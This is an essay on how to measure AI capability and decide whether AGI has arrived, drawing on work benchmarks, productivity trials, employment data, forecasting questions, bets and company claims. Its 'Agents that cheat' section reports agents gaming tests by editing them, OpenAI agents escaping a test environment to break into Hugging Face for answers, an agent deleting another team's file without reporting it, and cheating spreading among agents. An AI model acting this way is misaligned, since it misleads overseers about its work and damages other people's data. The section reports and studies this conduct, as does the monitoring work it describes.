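GPT-5 scored 38.8 percent on GDPval and, within weeks, 1.7 percent on the Remote Labor Index. The index's longer projects explain only part of the gap. A GDPval task takes a professional about seven hours on average. If GPT-5 had an independent 38.8 percent chance of completing each seven hours of work, it would have completed about 21 percent of projects of the index's median length. The kind of work probably matters more. GDPval consists largely of documents, spreadsheets and slides, which language models handle well, while the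 index has many video, sound and three-dimensional design projects, where an agent has to look at or listen to its own work to find mistakes.

The scoring rule can matter even more than the tasks. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave six models the kind of work Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as planning research and designing graphics. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements on average, but the work on every task would have been rejected or sent back for revision if a human had submitted it. The same work therefore scores 65 percent if testers give credit for each requirement met, and zero if they give credit only for work an employer could use as it is.

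The remaining requirements may also be the hardest to meet. In a pilot experiment, Astra set a limit so low that 22 percent of runs could not return an answer, then presented those failures as an important finding about the models. However, Hong and colleagues had dropped one task, which was to make a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably at the first attempt. If testers remove each task once a machine can do it, their score will understate how much work machines have taken over.

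Other tests measure how well an agent handles a whole working day. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) describes a simulation in which agents work for nine hours and must follow company rules as their duties change. Fable 5.2 completed 69.6 percent of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4 percent, but 13 of the 18 models completed fewer than 20 percent.

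| Test | Work | What counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | A single professional task | Experts rate it at least equal to a professional's | GPT-5: 38.8%; GPT-5.4: 83% |
| Remote Labor Index | A whole freelance project | A reasonable client would accept it, and it is at least as good as a professional's | GPT-5: 1.7%; Fable 5.2: 41.3% |
| Epoch AI's office tasks | Research, graphics and other staff work | Share of requirements met | Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra: 65% |
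| ORGWorld | A simulated nine-hour day | The agent completes the day's duties | Fable 5.2: 69.6% |

The scoring method can even change which of two models ranks higher. On AA-Briefcase, another test of office work, Fable 5.2 met more of the written requirements than Opus 5.5, but Opus 5.5 ranked slightly higher when judges compared the two models' results directly (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*).

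### Developers who were slower with AI

A model can do well on tests of work and still not help the people who use it. In early 2025, METR tested whether AI helped 16 experienced programmers, who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

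The programmers took 19 percent longer when they could use AI. They had expected it to save them 24 percent of their time, and afterwards they still thought it had saved 20 percent. People's own reports can therefore be wrong even about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down.

The programmers had far more knowledge of their projects than the AI did, and the projects had high standards. In a small follow-up, METR had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 tasks from such projects. Its code passed the automated tests 38 percent of the time, but none of it was ready to use. Problems included missing documentation and too few new tests. Most coding benchmarks, and many of the tasks behind METR's time horizons, check only whether the code works.

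METR began a larger trial in August 2025 with newer models and published the results in February 2026. Programmers from the first trial were now about 18 percent faster with AI, and new recruits about 4 percent faster, though both estimates were compatible with no effect. By then many programmers did not want to work without AI, so some refused to take part and others held back the tasks where they expected AI to help most. Both choices would make AI look less useful than it was, so METR considered the estimates unreliable and changed the design.

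The 19 percent slowdown is therefore evidence about early 2025, not about current models. Franzen reports that Fable 5.2 scored 49.1 percent and GPT-6 Astra 42.8 percent on FrontierCode 2.0, which tests whether code is good enough to add to a real open-source project. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, which also suggests that AI now helps at least some programmers a great deal. But nobody has repeated the original trial with these models, and it would be hard to find a representative group of programmers willing to work without AI.

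### What employment figures can show

If machines could do most jobs, employment statistics might show it. Studies from 2026 mostly compare occupations by their "exposure" to AI, an estimate of how many of each occupation's tasks AI could do or help with.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young…* that US employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. In *Generative AI* (2026), the Banque de France found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but it could not detect a fall in the total number of employees. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring. Head Topics reported in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026) that youth hiring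 in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure.

The American and French results fit the theory that companies use AI for simple work they once gave to beginners. They also fit an ordinary hiring slowdown that happened to hit office jobs harder. The Canadian result shows that young people can lose out for reasons unrelated to AI. Where the law makes it expensive to dismiss permanent staff, as in France, employers will cut hiring long before the number of employees falls.

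Even if economists could isolate AI's effect on employment, that effect would not measure what AI can do. Companies need time to reorganise their work, and some jobs legally require a person. Lower prices can also increase demand. If AI lets one translator do the work of two and customers order twice as many translations at the lower price, the number of translators stays the same. Employment could therefore barely change for years after machines became capable of most jobs. It could also fall sharply because of a narrow system that did one common job well.

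### Agents that cheat

An agent can also pass a test of work without doing the work. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, defines "reward hacking" as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. For example, an agent asked to fix a program might change the tests so that the broken program passes. NIST, the US standards agency, describes a related problem in which agents solve a task using information the testers did not mean them to have.

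The most serious known case was in July 2026, when a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity test (InternetUA, *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти*, 2026).

Those figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It tests each model repeatedly on 25 scenarios in 11 environments (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

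| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Testers cannot correct a benchmark score by subtracting these rates, because the opportunities to cheat differ from test to test. If an agent completes 40 of 100 tasks properly and passes 10 more by cheating, it scores 50 percent, and a fifth of its passes are false. Two models with the same score could therefore differ greatly in how many tasks they completed properly.

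Cheating also depends on what agents see other agents do. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. When the agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 percent cheated in the first round. Agents that rarely cheated alone cheated 94 percent of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, and most copied a cheat even when it was labelled as rejected. A model that passes a test honestly on its own may therefore cheat when a company runs many copies of it as a team.

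Testers can look for cheating, but they will miss some. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, uses a language model to review everything an agent did, and treats the resulting cheating rates as lower bounds. Efroni instead plants loopholes in the tasks so that software can detect when an agent uses one. This works only for the planted loopholes, and an agent may find others.

Human judges make some kinds of cheating harder. An agent cannot pass the Remote Labor Index by altering a scoring program, because people open its files and compare them with a professional's. However, in 2025 they spent an average of 11 minutes on each comparison, which is enough time to notice a missing video but perhaps not an invented number in a long financial report.

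## Attempts to settle whether AGI has arrived

Even after an honest test with competent judges, someone has to decide whether the result counts as AGI. Forecasters, gamblers and two large companies have tried to set the rule in advance to prevent later arguments, while others have simply announced that AGI is here.

### Metaculus's "weakly general AI"

The Metaculus user Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, asked forecasters to predict the date of a modest kind of AGI. Transpolitica's *Measuring AGI* lists the four things that a single system has to do:

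- Pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Prize's silver medal.
- Score at least 90 percent on a robust set of Winograd schemas, such as Winogrande.
- Reach the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam. It must work from images of the pages and have seen fewer than ten SAT exams in training.
- Learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and the normal controls, and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

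The system must also be "unified", for example by being able to explain its answers, so that nobody can win by combining four separate programs.

Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the business professor Ethan Mollick considered three of the four conditions met. He credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 with the SAT, which left only the Atari game. But the rules require a single system to meet all four conditions, and each of his three claims is disputable.

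The Loebner contest ended without awarding its silver medal, so nobody can say exactly what would have won it. Metaculus's administrators have interpreted the clause as requiring a test with reasonably well-informed judges who try to expose the machine. Jones and Bergen's interrogators hardly met that standard, since they mostly made small talk for five minutes. GPT-3 scored almost 90 percent on the original Winograd schemas but only about 78 percent on Winogrande. Outsiders cannot check that a model has seen fewer than ten SAT exams, because AI companies train on much of the public internet and seldom disclose their training data. The limit was a sensible defence against contamination in 2020, but it now makes a pass almost impossible to confirm.

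*Montezuma's Revenge* was a hard test in 2020 because the game gives rewards so rarely that a program pressing buttons at random learns almost nothing. The blog post *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games* argues that GPT-3 and Agent57, a DeepMind program that learned Atari games, resolved the question "in spirit" that year, and that the Atari clause keeps it open. This is too generous, since those were two separate systems and Agent57 needed vastly more than 100 hours of play. GPT-6 Astra's success at unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3 suggests that a current model could work out the rules of *Montezuma's Revenge*, though the ARC-AGI-3 games are turn-based and *Montezuma's Revenge* runs in real time. A company would gain little from passing a test on a 1980s game, so the condition may be unmet partly because nobody has tried very hard.

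Other readers think the question's criteria are too easy to meet. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *None of these indicators actually imply that the “AGI” meeting them would*, describes a scenario in which someone fine-tunes GPT-5 on SAT questions, Winogrande and *Montezuma's Revenge*. The result would be a single network that could explain its answers, but it would be no more general than before and might be worse at everything else.

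### Metaculus's "general AI"

A harder Metaculus question, also from 2020, has four conditions of its own. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on another forecasting site, preserves the older wording:

- Pass a two-hour Turing test in which people can send text, images and sound, and the judges ask difficult questions chosen to unmask the machine.
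- Assemble a large, detailed model of a Ferrari racing car from written instructions, using suitable robotic hardware.
- Average at least 90 percent on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam in many subjects, with at least 75 percent in every subject.
- Solve at least 90 percent of the interview-level problems in a programming benchmark called APPS, with one attempt at each.

The 75 percent minimum had been removed by March 2026, according to the copy of the question in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*. There is a good reason to drop such a rule: if more than a quarter of the official answers in one subject were wrong, a system that knew every correct answer would score below 75 percent. But people who forecast under the old rule were predicting a slightly harder event.

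The Turing test clause has become a poorer measure of AGI since 2020 because companies now train their models to refuse dangerous requests, which its author could hardly have expected. A judge can often expose a model by asking how to make a chemical weapon, so a model clever enough to pass could still fail until someone built a version without those refusals. The Ferrari clause requires physical skill, so a system that could do every office job in the world would not count as AGI until it could also control a robot's hands.

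The question can resolve in three ways. Someone can demonstrate a system that meets all the conditions, or a system's developers can make a "confident credible statement" that it could meet them. Failing that, the question's author and two AI experts of his choice can decide by majority vote. A company could therefore settle the question without running the tests if people believed its statement.

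The Manifold market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* was to resolve according to whether "industry experts" agreed, and one trader refused to bet on those terms because they considered such experts biased. Traders on another Manifold market, *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, gave a 76 percent chance that the system that resolves Metaculus's strong AGI question will not deserve the name AGI. Only a handful of people had traded, and the market's creator will decide the answer by personal judgement.

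Both Metaculus questions were still open in the second half of 2026. The median forecasts have moved back and forth:

| Date of forecast | "Weakly general AI" | "General AI" |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | October 2028 | April 2038 |
| February 2025 | 2026 | April 2030 |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| March 2026 | not available | September 2032 |
| June 2026 | June 2028 | not available |
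| Second half of 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

In the latest Metaculus forecasts, the middle half of the probability fell between September 2026 and November 2029 for the weak question and between March 2028 and October 2036 for the harder one.

Between February 2025 and June 2026, the median forecast date for the weak question moved later by about two years, even though AI was improving faster than most forecasters had expected. Perhaps forecasters were learning more about the question's rules than about AI, and had realised that a very capable model might not meet the Atari clause for years.

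Forecasts on a third Metaculus question suggest the same thing. Forecasters there expect superintelligent AI about 28 months after weakly general AI. Counting from September 2027, that would be January 2030, ten months before the median date for "general AI". This date is rough, because it adds two medians from questions that different people answered. But superintelligence could sensibly come before general AI only if "general AI" has come to mean something like the ability to assemble a model Ferrari.

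### Two public bets

People who bet on AI have more reason than forecasters to argue about wording, so they tend to write longer rules. In 2002 Mitchell Kapor, founder of the software company Lotus, bet Ray Kurzweil that no machine would pass a Turing test by 2029. The $20,000 stake will go to charity. Three judges will each interview the machine and three humans for two hours apiece, a total of 24 hours. To pass, the machine must convince at least two judges that it is human, and the judges must rank it at least as human as two of the three people.

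GPT-4.5's success in five-minute chats would not win Kurzweil the bet, which requires two-hour interviews. The longer interviews address the complaint that a short test rewards tricks, but not the complaint that the machine has to pretend to be human. If Kurzweil wins, a machine will have kept up the pretence for two hours, but people will still disagree about whether that takes general intelligence.

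Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and a well-known critic of AI companies, made a broader bet with Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI. They chose ten tasks, with a deadline at the end of 2027. According to AGI Society, they specified that completing at least eight would be strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. The tasks fall roughly into four groups:

- Following a new film, or a new novel, well enough to answer questions about the characters and their motives.
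- Writing short biographies without invented facts, and legal briefs without invented cases.
- Learning almost any new video game within hours, writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description, and turning any published mathematical proof into a form that a computer can check.
- Writing a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, writing a screenplay worthy of an Oscar, and making a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize, all with little or no human help.

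The evidence for success is strongest for video games and proofs. Astra mastered the ARC-AGI-3 games, which are simpler than most commercial ones, and AI systems have put major new proofs into checkable form. The evidence is weaker for code, since the best model produced usable work on only about half the tasks in FrontierCode 2.0, where the standard is lower than "bug-free". AI has also solved famous mathematical problems, but the judges would have to decide whether the solutions count as Nobel-quality discoveries and how much people helped.

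A system must complete at least eight of the ten tasks, so it has to succeed at one or more of the three that call for prize-winning work. Hardly any human could complete eight, so a pass would be impressive evidence, but a failure would be little evidence about whether a system is as general as an ordinary person. According to Transpolitica, Marcus proposed five tests in 2022 that included working as a cook in an unfamiliar kitchen. The ten tasks leave out cooking, so an AI without a body can win the bet for Brundage.

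### The clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", and Microsoft's commercial rights were to end once AGI existed. OpenAI's Charter defined AGI, but it was hard to tell from the definition on which day those rights would end. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) describes what happened to this arrangement.

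In December 2024 The Information reported that, under an agreement from the previous year, OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Profit is easier to measure than intelligence, although people could still dispute whether a system is "able to generate" that much. But the criterion has little construct validity as a definition of AGI. A narrow program that placed advertisements extremely well might earn $100 billion, and a generally intelligent system might never do so if competitors sold similar systems cheaply.

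In October 2025 the companies added a referee. OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI. A good deal depended on the panel's verdict:

- OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.
- Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first.
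- Microsoft's rights to models and products would last until 2032 and would now include models developed after AGI.

OpenAI therefore stood to gain from an early verdict and Microsoft from a late one. That was a good reason to use an outside panel, but the companies did not publish the standard it would apply. In February 2026 they said the contractual definition and the process had not changed.

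Two months later, the payments stopped depending on the verdict. OpenAI (2026) announced on April 27 that it will keep sharing the same percentage of its revenue with Microsoft through 2030, up to a fixed total, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft keeps its licence through 2032, but OpenAI can now license the same technology to others. Willison and The Verge both concluded that the AGI clause was dead.

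The companies' agreement had relied first on a concept of AGI, then on a sum of money, then on a panel, and finally on dates and a cap. Dates don't help anyone recognise AGI, but both companies can plan around them, and neither can bring them forward by announcing that AGI has arrived. A clause based on a specific event, such as a score on a named test, could have been workable, but each company would then have had reason to fight over the choice of test, and OpenAI would have had reason to train for it.

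The April terms are evidence that two companies with excellent lawyers and opposite interests preferred not to depend on a definition of AGI. They do not prove that AGI is impossible to define. They are not a forecast either, because OpenAI might have given up the clause for either of two reasons. It might have thought AGI was far off, or it might have wanted something else more, such as the freedom to sell its products through other cloud companies, which it got in the same agreement.

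### September 2026

Four months later, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a statement that could have started a dispute under the old terms. At the launch of GPT-6 Astra, he said that people might look back and ask when AGI was created. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) quotes his answer as "I think it might be about this model". According to AGI Society, he also said, speaking for himself, "I do think we're there".

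In *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, Bauschard (2026) points out that Brockman was making a historical claim, not saying that OpenAI had tested Astra for AGI and it had passed. The first smartphone began the smartphone era without every feature of later phones. On this reading, Brockman's remark is hard to test now because he was predicting what people will say in a few years. Bauschard's own verdict was "proto-AGI".

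Jensen Huang was much less cautious when he said that AGI "has arrived". TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* notes that it was his second such announcement of the year. Revell (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, reports that OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, with 400,000 more to come. Huang's company profits when people believe that more chips produce AGI, so his statement is weak evidence, though he could still be right. OpenAI's own chief executive, by contrast, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

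Investors did not behave as though AGI had arrived. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, explains that economists would look for signs of AGI in real interest rates, meaning interest rates after inflation. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, and companies with very profitable projects want to borrow more, so rates should rise if investors expect explosive growth. Real rates are a useful check on whether investors believe the most dramatic forecasts, but a poor test of whether AGI exists, because investors can be wrong and a machine could meet several definitions of AGI without making the economy grow much faster.

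### Comparing Astra with the proposed tests

Since neither Brockman nor Huang had named a test, AGI Society compared Astra's published results with tests others had proposed. Some of the evidence was strong. Astra scored 97.6 percent on FrontierMath's hardest tier and almost 100 percent on ARC-AGI-3 when the harness preserved its reasoning between moves. It scored much lower on several benchmarks of practical computer work, including 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, 57.9 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 41.4 percent on AutomationBench.

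For other tests, there was no result for Astra. AGI Society's entries for the imitation game and the Lovelace test cite evidence from earlier GPT models. An earlier model's success in the imitation game does not show that Astra would also succeed, because Jones and Bergen's experiments showed that success depends heavily on the prompt. Someone would have to run the test on Astra to find out.

The most important missing result is Astra's score on GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, because it bears on the definition of AGI in OpenAI's Charter. EconoTimes reported in October that OpenAI had not published a score. Other evidence suggests that Astra does not meet the definition. It succeeded on only about 21 percent of projects in the Remote Labor Index, where a typical professional would be expected to manage at least half.

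The Navier–Stokes proof that OpenAI disclosed within days of the two statements does not clearly support them, because it came from an internal model that, according to OpenAI, was more capable than Astra. AGI Society warns against crediting one system with what several systems have done. If one model can prove theorems and another can run an office, a company has two specialised systems, and nobody has shown that either is general. Metaculus included the word "unified" in its rules to prevent this kind of combined credit.

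The proof is better evidence for a claim about OpenAI than about Astra. If the stronger model can also do everything Astra can, Brockman may have been right about the period but wrong about the model. Outsiders could not check this in September because OpenAI had not released the stronger model.

### The case that AGI is here

The best argument for AGI's arrival, which does not depend on Astra, comes from Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig. They argued in 2023 that language models had already crossed the important line because they could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. Earlier AI programs each did one job, whereas users keep inventing new jobs for these models. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig compared the models to ENIAC, the 1945 machine that people now recognise as the first general-purpose electronic computer, although it was slow and unreliable by later standards.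 Musser adds Agüera y Arcas's observation that today's models can use other programs to make up for their weaknesses, such as a calculator for arithmetic.

Four researchers at the University of California San Diego, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, made a similar case in a comment in *Nature* in early 2026. They argued that critics demand things of machines that they don't demand of people. No human is perfect or able to do everything, and nobody thinks an intelligent alien would have to resemble us. We judge other people to be intelligent from what they say and do, without inspecting their brains. By that standard, they argued, the models of the time already had general intelligence.

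This is a strong reply to anyone who points to a single silly mistake. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that he would "eat my hat" if Astra did not fail at trivial things that an eight-year-old can do. He is probably right. On *Humanity's First Exam*, Astra got about 3 percent wrong on questions that most adults find easy. But the adults got 9 percent wrong, so occasional failures at easy questions are not enough to rule out general intelligence.

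The argument from fairness works less well for systematic weaknesses. A person who forgets every conversation overnight is seriously impaired, even if we still call them intelligent, and most definitions of AGI require a machine to do roughly what a healthy adult can. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig avoid this problem by setting a low bar for performance. Someone who accepts their definition should agree that AGI arrived in 2023, and so has no reason to call September 2026 a turning point.

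### The case against

Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, was more complimentary than his reputation would suggest. He called Astra impressive and felt vindicated, because he had argued for years that AI needs explicit models of the world and Astra wrote such models in its notes while playing ARC-AGI-3. He questioned how robust this ability is, and expected Astra to do best where a computer can check the answer and to have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks. He also complained that OpenAI had given early access to enthusiasts but not sceptics. Results on practical work since then mostly match his expectations, though Astra is better at such work than any model was a year earlier.

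Ben Goertzel told Musser that Astra only did things he could do, though faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. The first complaint is odd coming from someone who helped name AGI, since a machine that could do whatever an able person can, but faster, would meet most definitions of AGI. His point about creativity is more serious, but it has become harder to defend as a claim about AI in general. Since September, AI systems have found the main ideas for several proofs that mathematicians had failed to find for decades. A defender of Goertzel could reply that mathematics is a special case, or that Astra itself did not find most of those ideas.

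Joscha Bach would still object after any number of such results, because he is asking how a system came by its abilities, and no score on an exam or a job can show that. He thinks that a truly intelligent system would be more compact than a human, would have read far less, and would still learn and reason much better. This is a very high bar, since a machine that learned only as efficiently as people do might not meet it.

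The two sides agree about most of what the models can do, but disagree about whether a wide range of abilities is enough for AGI, as Agüera y Arcas believes, or whether a system must also be reliable, creative or quick to learn.

### One claim, several verdicts

Aguilera Briones made this dependence explicit by testing one claim against each of the six groups of definitions, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. The claim was that current AI systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The last column of the table adds some later evidence.

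| What the definition counts | Verdict on the claim | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Performance on tasks | AGI | Models now match or beat professionals on most GDPval tasks |
| Replacing human workers | Undecided, for lack of evidence on jobs | Fable 5.2 succeeds at 41% of freelance projects; no large fall in total employment |
| Position on a scale of capabilities | Not AGI | No agreed set of tasks for rating the 2026 models |
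| A profile of human abilities | Not AGI | No full set of scores since GPT-5's 57% |
| Efficiency of learning | Not AGI | Astra needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of ARC-AGI-3 levels |
| No threshold | Refuses to give a verdict | None could change this |

The claim that AI systems outperform a well-educated adult on many tasks is appealing partly because it mixes two standards. Outperforming people on many tasks is an easy standard to meet. The phrase "a well-educated adult" comes from the much stricter definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, which requires a system to match such a person across all ten of their domains. Readers may assume that the systems have met the strict standard when they have met only the easy one.

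Aguilera Briones chose, sorted and scored the definitions and applied them to the claim without a second judge, and says that other people need to repeat the exercise. But the disagreement between the verdicts doesn't depend much on the scoring, because a test of learning and a count of jobs measure different things. The individual verdicts are less secure. For example, the learning group's negative verdict relied on a best contest score of 24 percent on ARC-AGI-2, which has since risen above 90 percent.

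The paper also draws on the philosopher W. B. Gallie, who argued that people will never stop disagreeing about concepts such as art and democracy, because using these words is partly a way of praising something. "Intelligence" is another such word. If "AGI" is too, more evidence about machines will change some people's minds but will not make everyone agree on a definition.

### Who should decide

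Aguilera Briones therefore wants people to ask what a definition measures, but also who wrote it, who profits from the verdict, who certifies the result, whether outsiders can check that result, and who may change the definition. An interested party can write a good definition, but such a definition warrants the same caution as a safety standard written by the company it regulates.

None of the attempts so far does well on every question. Metaculus publishes its rules and has no obvious stake in the answer, but the person who wrote its "general AI" question picks the experts who would settle a dispute, and the wording has changed since people began forecasting. OpenAI and Microsoft agreed on an independent panel but kept their definition private. Brockman and Huang gave no rule that anyone could check. ARC Prize writes, runs and replaces its own tests, which gives it a lot of power. It used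 that power cautiously after Astra's success, saying it was "not claiming that it is AGI".

Aguilera Briones argues that governments and other public bodies should be able to contest, certify and revise the threshold for AGI. Otherwise, a country that buys AI from abroad may also adopt the seller's view of what the product is. A public body would have less reason than a developer to declare AGI early, but it would need access to the models and staff who could test them. A government could also have its own reasons to announce that a national company had reached AGI first, or to postpone a law that AGI would trigger.

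Whoever decides whether AGI has arrived will also need to say what the decision is for. A regulator worried about cyberattacks can test whether a system can carry them out, and a labour ministry can count the jobs that machines do, without waiting for a verdict on AGI. For those who still want a verdict, a panel could report which published definitions a system meets and which it fails, and outsiders could check the panel's work.
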